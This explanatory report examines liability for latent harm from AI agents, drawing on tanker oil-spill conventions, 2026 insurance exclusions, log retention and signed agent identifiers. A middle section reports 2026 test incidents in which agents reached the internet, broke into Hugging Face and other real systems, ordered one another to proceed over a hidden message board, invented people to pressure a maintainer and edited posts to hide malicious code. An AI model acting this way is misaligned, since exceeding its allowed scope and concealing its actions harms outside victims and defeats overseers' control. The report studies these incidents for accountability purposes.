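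### Companies that own one ship

Shipping groups commonly put each vessel into a separate company, often registered in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. One reason is to protect the group's other ships from arrest, in which a court, at a claimant's request, holds a ship in port until its owner provides security for the claim. Many countries allow claimants to arrest not only the ship involved in the claim but also another ship with the same owner. If each ship belongs to a different company, claimants usually have no second ship to arrest.

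When the ship sinks, the company loses its only substantial asset, and the insurance money for the hull normally goes first to the bank that financed the ship. The law may also reduce what the owner owes. An 1851 American statute lets owners limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the payment due for the voyage.

The tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. Britain and France eventually recovered £3 million, partly because the company owned other tankers and the British were able to have one arrested in Singapore. They would not have had that leverage if the company had owned only the Torrey Canyon.

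### How the oil conventions work

The disaster led governments to negotiate two treaties, which they revised in 1992. The *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1992) makes the tanker's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as war and sabotage. It also channels claims to the owner by barring victims from suing the crew, the manager or the company that chartered the ship, unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Victims therefore don't need to find out who on board or ashore made the mistake. The owner can still try to recover the money from whoever did.

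In return, the owner's liability has a cap that rises with the size of the ship. In 2002, the cap was 3 million units of account for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 420 units for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 59.7 million. The unit is based on a basket of currencies and was then worth about €1.20. Owners lose the cap only if they caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

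A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to the cap and a certificate to prove it, and ports in member states must check. Victims can sue the insurer directly. Ship insurance often has a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the insurer reimburses only an owner who has already compensated the victims, which an owner with no money cannot do. The convention stops the insurer from using such a clause against victims, or from relying on the owner's bankruptcy or winding up. The insurer's liability stays capped even if the owner has lost the right to the cap, and the insurer can refuse to pay if the owner deliberately caused the damage.

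The second treaty created a fund to cover losses above the cap, and losses that the owner and insurer cannot pay. Shipowners accepted strict liability on condition that it was limited and the cargo side paid the rest, according to i-law's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contribute in proportion to the amount they receive. The fund collects much of the money after a spill, once it can roughly estimate the cost. For the Princess Empress, a small tanker that sank in the Philippines in 2023, it decided to collect another £5 million in 2025. By then it and the insurer had paid more than 34,000 claims, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025).

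Victims must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident. The six-year limit is tolerable for oil spills, which people notice quickly, but it would exclude many victims of latent harm. It can also bar claims from people who know about their loss. After the Bow Jubail spilled oil in the Netherlands in June 2018, some claimants notified the fund but did not sue, and the fund told them that they should have sued by 23 June 2024.

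### The Prestige

In November 2002 the Prestige, a tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, began leaking off north-western Spain. It broke in two and sank six days later, and about 63,000 tonnes of oil polluted the coast, damaging fisheries and tourism in Spain and France. The ship's registered owner was Mare Shipping.

The ship measured 42,820 tons, so the formula gave a cap of about 18.9 million units. IOPC Funds (2022), a report by the organisation that runs the fund, puts this at €22.8 million. The fund could pay up to €148.7 million more, bringing the maximum total to €171.5 million.

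The losses were far larger. IOPC Funds recorded in 2005 that Spain's government alone had claimed €662.5 million. The fund's director estimated the valid losses in Spain at €303 million or more, and the fund had paid the government €57.6 million. It had at first limited payments to 15 percent of each assessed loss, because it didn't know how many valid claims would arrive and had to treat all claimants equally. The Manville asbestos trust had the same difficulty. The oil fund's final rate was 15.22 percent. Spain had compensated many of the victims itself and then claimed from the fund, so taxpayers bore much of the shortfall.

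Spanish courts tried to make the insurer pay more. In 2016 the Supreme Court held the insurer, the London P&I Club, liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion (CMI database of shipping cases). In 2018 it ordered the captain and the insurer to pay more than €1.5 billion (*Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill*, Insurance Journal, 2018). But the policy contained a "pay to be paid" clause and required disputes to be arbitrated in London. In 2023 the English High Court refused to enforce the Spanish judgment.

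The compulsory insurance and the fund paid what the treaties required, while the much larger voluntary policy mainly led to two decades of litigation. The treaties' weakness was that the amounts they required were too low. Governments have since raised the limits, and countries that join a supplementary fund now have up to 750 million units (roughly $1 billion) available per spill.

### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

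The container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the port. The tanker regime did not apply, because the Dali carried containers and the United States has never joined the oil conventions.

Within a week the owner, Grace Ocean, and the manager, Synergy, asked a federal court to limit their liability under the 1851 statute. They calculated a limit of about $43.7 million by valuing the ship at up to $90 million, subtracting repair and salvage costs, and adding the payment for the voyage. An American court refuses the limit if the owner knew or should have known about the fault that caused the accident. WCBM's *Baltimore, business owners fight Dali owners’ bid to limit liability* (2026) reports that the city, the county and a group of businesses were still asking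 the judge to reject the limit in July 2026.

By then the companies had agreed to pay far more than the limit. They settled with the federal government for about $102 million in 2024 and later with Maryland for $2.25 billion. They could get some of the Maryland money back, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The companies could afford the settlements because shipowners' mutual insurers share large losses, which gave the Dali about $3 billion of liability cover.

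Most of the 54 original civil claims have been settled or withdrawn. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Judge Bredar dismissed most of the remaining economic claims on 25 August 2026. Under a 1927 Supreme Court precedent, a business that lost income because of the collapse cannot recover it unless the accident also damaged its own property. The city can still sue over a water main and the county over shorelines, and four cargo claims continue. The owners' claim against the shipbuilder, Hyundai, must go to another court.

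The oil conventions allow broader claims, since a fisherman or hotel owner can recover lost income without owning anything the oil touched. Any compulsory scheme for AI agents would also need a rule on purely financial losses, because a misdirected payment or a corrupted database often costs people money without damaging physical property.

### What insurers exclude and sell in late 2026

For years, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses that fit the general wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI to include any model that is trained on data and can produce text, images or code, which is broad enough to cover the models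 that AI agents use.

One of these exclusions is especially important for late harm. General liability insurance usually covers "completed operations", meaning injuries that happen after the insured has finished a job. The form in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from separate policies for products and completed operations. The broadest form does the same for ordinary general liability policies, and insurers can attach it to both occurrence and claims-made policies, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

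It is too early to know how many insurers will use the exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers filing them with state regulators, which they do before using them. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that this exclusion removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI.

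Cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover and clarified the wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But a typical cyber policy covers losses from a security event, such as a break-in. It may not count as a security event when an agent damages records using access its deployer gave it.

Specialist insurers are selling cover for some of the excluded risks. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for companies that deploy agents, available from January 2027. It covers events in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. It can pay for investigating the error, preserving evidence, correcting the output and resulting claims, including those for bodily injury. Limits vary widely. Insurance Business'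 *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports limits of $25 million or more per organisation, while partner insurers offering a small-business product from the insurer HSB can approve cover of up to $100,000 themselves (Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*).

The wording of any such policy determines whether it would pay for harm discovered years after the task. A specimen policy for technology companies from Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. (2023) is claims-made, like most insurance against professional errors. It would cover a claim in 2030 over an agent's mistake in 2027 only if the deployer were still renewing it or had bought a long enough extension. Many technology error policies also exclude bodily injury, on the assumption that general liability insurance covers it. If the deployer's general liability policy now excludes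 AI, neither policy would pay for bodily injury caused by an agent.

### A tanker regime for agents

The European Parliament proposed part of such a regime in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required to carry insurance. The European Commission never turned the proposal into a bill.

The case for compulsory insurance follows from the judgment-proof problem. A deployer with little money has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the benefit would go to its victims. Requiring insurance makes the deployer pay for the risk in advance through the premium. Victims with a direct claim against the insurer could also still pursue it after the deployer dissolved.

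The deployer is the closest equivalent to the tanker's registered owner, because it chooses the task, grants the agent access to data and is usually easier to identify than the subagent or model that made the mistake. But channelling every claim to the deployer would protect a developer that sold a faulty model. The insurer should therefore be able to recover what it pays from the developer, as a tanker owner can from others at fault. Recovery can be slow; in 2025 the oil fund was still pursuing the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the Prestige, in the French courts (Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025)).

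A scheme for agents would also need longer cover than the tanker treaties provide. It would have to insure the task, so that the insurer at the time of the task paid even if the injury came later. Another model is the cover for solicitors in England, whose insurers must cover claims for six years after a firm closes, even if the firm never pays the extra premium.

Someone would have to check that deployers were insured. Port authorities can turn away a tanker that has no insurance certificate, and developers or cloud companies could likewise refuse to run agents on sensitive work for customers without one. A deployer running an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid that check. Tanker insurance has a similar gap. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025) reports fears that some owners or insurers of ships carrying Russian oil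 would not pay after a spill, leaving more for the fund to cover.

An industry fund could compensate victims of uninsured agents and cover losses above the insured amount. Developers could contribute in proportion to the model usage they sell, much as oil companies contribute according to the oil they receive. Careful developers might object to paying for careless ones, so contributions should probably also depend on past losses.

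### Pricing, repeated errors and care

Insurers have few past claims to help them estimate what agents will cost them. If the law required cover now, they might charge too much or refuse to sell it, and small deployers would then have to stop work. A low cap would limit an insurer's losses on each deployer, and a fund that collects money after the harm doesn't need an accurate forecast. Governments could also start by requiring cover only for work that puts strangers at serious risk, such as handling medical records, and exempt lower-risk work, such as processing a restaurant's invoices.

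A more serious difficulty is that one model's error can affect thousands of deployers at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the deployers use one model and its fault harms all their customers together, the expected cost is still $10 million, but it comes from a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion, which would ruin an insurer with $50 million.

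Some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event, according to Claims Journal. If a compulsory scheme allowed them, it would leave victims without cover when losses were greatest. The scheme would instead need to cap insurers' total payments for one fault, with the fund, and perhaps the state, responsible for losses above the cap. Even then, if the total available were too low, every victim would receive the same small fraction of their claim, as happened after the Prestige oil spill.

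Insurance can also make deployers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. In the earlier example of checks that cost $20,000 and save $50,000 in expected losses, the saving would go to the insurer. If the insurer can confirm that the deployer ran the checks, it can offer a discount between $20,000 and $50,000, and both gain. If it can't, a fully insured deployer has no financial reason to run them. Shavell's 2005 work on compulsory insurance also concluded that the requirement works well when insurers can observe how careful the insured are, and may do harm when they can't.

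Agents may be easier for an insurer to supervise than people, since it could require complete logs and sample them. Fortune (2025) reports that the start-up AIUC already audits agents and prices insurance according to the results. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says that one customer obtained AIUC's certificate in four weeks. But an audit before launch reveals little about how carefully a deployer will check a particular job. An insurer would learn more from seeing the deployer compare results with the original data. A deductible would also leave the deployer with some of the loss.

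### The clinic example

Under the policies common in late 2026, the patient would probably recover nothing from insurance. The company's error policy would have ended when the company dissolved, and its general policy might exclude AI.

Under a regime modelled on the tanker conventions, the patient could sue the insurer that covered the migration, even though the company no longer existed. The patient would have to show that the migration removed the allergy field and that this caused the injury, but not which subagent was responsible or that anyone was careless. If the cap were $1 million, the insurer would pay that and the fund would pay the other $1 million. The six-year longstop would leave the patient three years to sue, while someone injured seven years after the migration would get nothing.

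If all 300 patients suffered the same loss, their claims would total $600 million. The insurer and the fund together would pay at most $60 million, so each patient would receive $200,000.

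## The 2026 test intrusions and the records a finished run leaves

Even with strict liability and compulsory insurance, a victim must show whose agents caused the harm. Between July and October 2026, several organisations published accounts of how they had worked out whose agents were responsible after AI agents entered outside computer systems during tests. Some of the agents had stopped running months earlier. The investigators had large technical teams and held the logs themselves, so few victims of an ordinary agent error could do as well.

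The tests measured how well AI models can attack computer systems. In a typical test, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, the testers switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Some agents then looked for the answer outside the simulation, on systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

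Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated virtual computers). The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell which credentials the intruder had touched, but it didn't know which model the agents used. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

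OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its agents got out to the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in their research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the same account had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

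OpenAI could have found the problem sooner from earlier records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand why those messages mattered, and the tests resumed two days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, produced the most detailed reconstruction. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company traced about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face matched its platform's logs with some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. It got the agents' logs only because it reached that machine while stopping the attack.

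Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the research models involved and locked away their weights.

### Anthropic's search of old runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, agents in four runs attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

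Anthropic wrote to the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began helping them repair the damage. They found out only because Anthropic had kept its logs, searched them and chosen to tell the victims.

In August, while gathering logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set of runs that the first search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth intrusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs, including those of subagents. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed, finding no further case as serious as the four.

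### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents in ten of them had acted against real people or organisations since 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Mythos 5. The tenth used a model from OpenAI.

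In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm.

| Tester | When the agents acted | Who noticed | When the victims heard |
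|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By early August |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

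Where someone was watching for suspicious activity, detection took only days. The January run went unnoticed for at least six months, even though the company that ran it had the full log the whole time.

### What the investigators needed

Anthropic could find the January run because the log still existed and someone eventually knew where to look. A log is of limited use if nobody can tell which instance produced it. At OpenAI, many runs shared credentials for an internal service, so an entry made with those credentials did not by itself identify an instance. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. An investigator who assumed that each account belonged to one agent would have blamed the wrong run for some of the activity.

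The investigators also had to find out what each agent had been told, and by whom. In its instructions, Anthropic told the agents that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. The agents did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Someone who had only the list of the agents' actions would see a model attacking strangers, and would need the instructions and network settings to see that people at both companies had also made mistakes.

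At OpenAI, some of the instructions came from other agents. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the improvised message board and set a six-minute deadline. No person had given that order. OpenAI had never meant the message board to exist, so a log of only the approved channels would have missed the order.

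Records are less reliable if agents can change them. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four incidents, but an investigator can't know in advance whether an agent has concealed anything. The safest log is one the agent can add to but not edit, stored where its credentials don't give it access.

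Finally, someone must hold the record and be willing to share it. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings within a day. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organization read the unredacted logs of the AISI case. An ordinary victim has no such agreement and would usually need a court to order disclosure. New European product liability rules will make such orders easier to get in some cases.

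### Asking the model afterwards

Even when a model is preserved, a new instance's explanation of why an earlier one went wrong is only a guess. The investigations of Mythos 5 show how misleading such explanations can be.

Anthropic tested how closely a new instance's judgment of a situation matches the original's. During the January-to-July incidents, its agents often treated real websites as part of a simulation. Researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence, one at a time, from the run in which the model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The new instances judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the original instance had clearly recognised this only about 1 percent of the time. Unlike the new instances, the original had hours of earlier work in its context and had already committed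 to a plan.

A new instance that receives the earlier context can still give a misleading answer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the AISI case from a summary of the agent's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it carry on with the task in a simulation.

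With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. An investigator who had only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model would never have attacked if it had known the facts.

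The answers also depend on the question. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 admitted possible real harm 13 percent of the time when researchers asked normally and 27 percent when they told it that its answer was a private note. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases.

A complete log is good evidence of what an instance received and did, but much weaker evidence of why, even when it includes the original instance's reasoning. In July, Anthropic wrote that its agents had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

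That weakness may matter less in a civil claim than in safety research. A court deciding whether a deployer was negligent looks at what the deployer instructed, allowed and checked. It may also need to know whether a precaution would have prevented the harm, which a stored log can help test by experiment. Anthropic restarted its agent from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The agent stopped at once in 90 percent of trials when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

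A claimant could use a similar experiment to argue that a clear instruction at the right moment would probably have prevented an error. The result would not be conclusive, because the researchers had to simulate the outside world's responses and started each trial partway through the run. Some models also recognise a simulation too easily, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the full log and the same version of the model.

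### How long a company must keep its logs

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These include systems used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide which emergency patients to treat first. The provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

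These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the timetable that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a deployer in Europe may have no specific duty under the Act to keep an agent's logs. Even after that, the rules will not cover many agents, because moving or reformatting data is not in itself a high-risk use.

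Six months is short compared with the time victims have to sue. In England, a person injured by someone's negligence normally has three years from the injury or from learning of it, whichever is later. For property damage or financial loss, the period is six years from the damage or three from its discovery, but no more than 15 years from the careless act. A deployer that kept its logs for only the minimum could have deleted them before Anthropic found its January intrusion, even though that attack was serious and a well-equipped company was looking for it. A missing field in a database could easily go unnoticed for longer.

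The difference is understandable, because the Act's logging rules are mainly meant to help companies and regulators monitor systems in use. A provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for longer, until ten years after putting the system on the market. Ten years later, a claimant might therefore be able to find out how the provider designed and tested the system, but not what the system did on the day it caused the harm.

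An agent's log can contain a copy of everything the agent read, including medical records and passwords. Keeping every log until the longstop expires would be a simple remedy, and storage is cheap, but fifteen years of such logs would attract thieves and expose the data of people who were never involved in a dispute.

A better compromise is to keep a short record for much longer than the full log. It could list the task, the instructions, the model version, the agent's permissions and the items the agent changed. The deployer could also keep a hash of the full log, a short code computed from the file, to check whether a copy that turns up later has been altered. But a hash can't restore a deleted log, and the short record would not contain enough to restart the agent as Anthropic did. These limits are a reason to keep the full log for several years, under strict access rules, when the work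 could seriously injure people.

### The duty to preserve evidence and the duty to delete it

Even without a fixed retention period, American federal courts require a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. The company must then suspend routine deletion of relevant records, a step known as a litigation hold. English court rules similarly require lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is in prospect.

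Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and they are permanently lost, the court can order whatever is needed to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. Harsher measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that carelessly deletes an agent's logs may therefore face only mild consequences.

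The duty to preserve evidence often begins too late in cases of latent harm. If nobody has noticed an error by the time the logs are due for deletion, nobody can foresee a claim, and the company can lawfully delete them. The duty also favors careless deployers, because a company that never checks its agents' work can keep deleting logs, whereas finding a dangerous error would require it to preserve them. A fixed retention period for dangerous work would remove that advantage because it would apply whether or not the company checks.

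The duty to preserve evidence also normally falls only on the parties to the expected lawsuit. A cloud company or developer that holds a copy of the log usually doesn't have to preserve it for a dispute between other people unless a court orders it to or it has agreed to. The copy may be gone before a victim knows whom to ask for it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for their stated purpose, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. It makes an exception for data that a company needs to bring or defend legal claims. The exception clearly covers a claim that someone has made or is about to make, but it is harder to use as a reason for keeping everyone's data for 15 years in case a claim appears. A law that required retention for a stated period would give deployers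 a firmer basis for keeping the data, provided the period was proportionate to the risk.

The two duties conflicted sharply in a dispute over ChatGPT. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. Its obligation to keep new logs ended that September. The publishers had a plausible need for the evidence, but the order affected a vast number of people because the court had no narrower set of records to preserve. If logs identified each task and the people it concerns, a court could order a company to preserve a few runs instead of everything.

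### Identifiers for agent instances

Chan and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that agent instances carry identifiers. They compare this to aviation, where a crash investigator needs to know which aircraft crashed and what is known about others of the same model. An agent's identifier would likewise refer to one instance and link to information about the system behind it, such as its safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The organisation running the agent would issue the identifier and attach it to what the agent does. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for agents that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

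An identifier that anyone can copy proves little, so practical schemes add digital signatures. The signer has two linked keys. The private key, which stays secret, produces a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the private key and that the message has not changed since. Companies can use such signatures to record who authorised an agent, an arrangement called signed delegation. For a chain of agents, it could work like this:

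1. An organisation that others trust checks the deployer's identity and issues a certificate linking the deployer to its public key.
2. The deployer signs a statement that a particular orchestrator may do a particular task, with access to named systems, until a set time.
3. The orchestrator creates a key for each subagent and signs a narrower statement for it, attaching the deployer's statement.
4. When a subagent asks another system to do something, it presents the whole chain and signs the request with its own key.
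5. The receiving system checks every signature and expiry time, and checks that no statement grants more than the one before it. It then stores the chain with its record of the request.

The last step is especially useful for latent harm because the receiving system keeps its own evidence of who sent the subagent, which survives even if the deployer deletes its logs or closes. Even if the subagent's key expires after an hour, a court can check the signatures years later, as long as someone keeps the certificates and a reliable record of when the signatures were made.

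America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on standards of this kind. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. The centre proposed building on existing standards, such as the one that lets a person give an app access to an online account without handing over the password. It asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to link its actions to a person's approval, and how to make its logs hard to tamper with. The first question matters a great deal for short-lived instances, because if all of a deployer's agents share one permanent identity, an investigator can find the deployer but perhaps not the instance. Using a separate identity for each task makes the instance traceable, but only if someone keeps a record linking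 each identity to the deployer. The paper proposed a demonstration project and placed no requirements on companies.

### What a signature proves

A valid chain proves that the holder of the deployer's key approved certain permissions and that the request came from someone holding the subagent's key. It doesn't show whether the subagent did its work correctly, what its reasoning was, or whether anyone checked the result. For example, a subagent with permission to edit patient records can wrongly delete an allergy and still sign the request validly. The chain identifies the model only if the statement names it, and even then a deployer could name the wrong one unless the company hosting the model also signs.

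Keys can also be stolen, and a stolen key produces valid signatures. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using real users' credentials found on the public internet, and later forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own services. Requests made with these credentials appeared to come from authorised users. Keys that expire quickly and work for only one task would make theft less useful, but would not prevent an agent from taking over the system that issues them.

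An agent without an identifier is even harder to deal with. Services could refuse such agents, as banks refuse anonymous customers, but an agent that imitates a human user might get through. Refusing all unidentified visitors would also exclude people with good reasons for staying anonymous. Identifiers are therefore more useful in commercial work, where both sides want a record, than against intrusions. For example, a hospital can require a signed delegation from every agent that edits its records, and an honest contractor has no reason to object.

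Tracing an act to a deployer also doesn't ensure that the deployer can pay. This is one reason a recent proposal would have certificates belong to an A-corp, a new kind of company for AI agents that also holds property. Signatures can't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic owed its victims anything, which is a question of American liability law.

### The clinic example

The European rule on logs would not have helped the injured patient. It does not apply yet, moving records is probably not a high-risk use, and the company, which deleted logs after six months, would have met its minimum anyway. The company never had a duty to preserve the logs as evidence, because nobody knew that allergies were missing from the records while the logs existed.

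If the clinic's new system had stored the signed delegation chain with every change, the clinic could still see three years later which subagent wrote the patient's record, who authorized it and, if the signed statement named the model, which model it used. The patient would know which of the two developers to investigate, but would still have to prove that that developer's model was defective. The other 299 patients would benefit more, because the clinic could find every record the subagent had changed and restore the missing allergies before anyone else received the wrong drug.

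## Developer, deployer or user: American law and the bills of 2026

A victim who traces a harm to a company through a log or a chain of signatures still needs a legal ground for making that company pay. In the United States, these grounds come mainly from state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Congress has been slow to legislate on AI, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main routes to redress in the near term.

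### Careless people and defective models

Shutting down an agent instance doesn't defeat a negligence claim, because the claim is about what people did. A deployer may have chosen a model without testing it on similar work, let an agent overwrite data it only needed to read, or accepted the result without looking at it. Contracts, emails and invoices can show such decisions, and companies often keep these longer than an agent's log. If a deployer promised its customer a final check and never did one, a claimant may be able to prove carelessness without the log. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that existing law may reach companies that deploy or oversee risky agents.

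A developer can also be negligent, for example by releasing a model without adequate tests or warnings. Skipping a precaution can be negligent even if few others in the industry take it. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* is therefore a little too pessimistic about such claims when it says developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the harm. But the claimant must name a precaution that was available, and for many model errors nobody knows a reliable one.

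Product liability focuses on the model rather than the developer's conduct. This difference is limited in design cases, because many American states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A model that drops a field from one record in a thousand may not be defective if no affordable model did better.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product insofar as her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let claims continue against Google as a supplier of the underlying technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

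### Why an employer's liability doesn't carry over

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a tort that an employee commits at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this rule doesn't extend to AI agents, because the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. Committing a tort means breaching a legal duty, and the law imposes no duties on software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, accordingly treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent.

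If a clerk at a data company carelessly leaves the allergies out of a patient's record, the company must pay for any resulting harm, however well it ran its office. If a subagent makes the same mistake, the company must pay only if the patient can prove that someone at the company was careless. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing the clerk with software, even if the software makes as many mistakes.

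O'Keefe considers two ways to close this gap. Legislators could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights, or courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe prefers legal duties because agents may soon act in ways that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, which would leave judges with no human conduct to compare. That worry is reasonable for future agents, but courts can easily make the comparison when an agent makes a clerical error.

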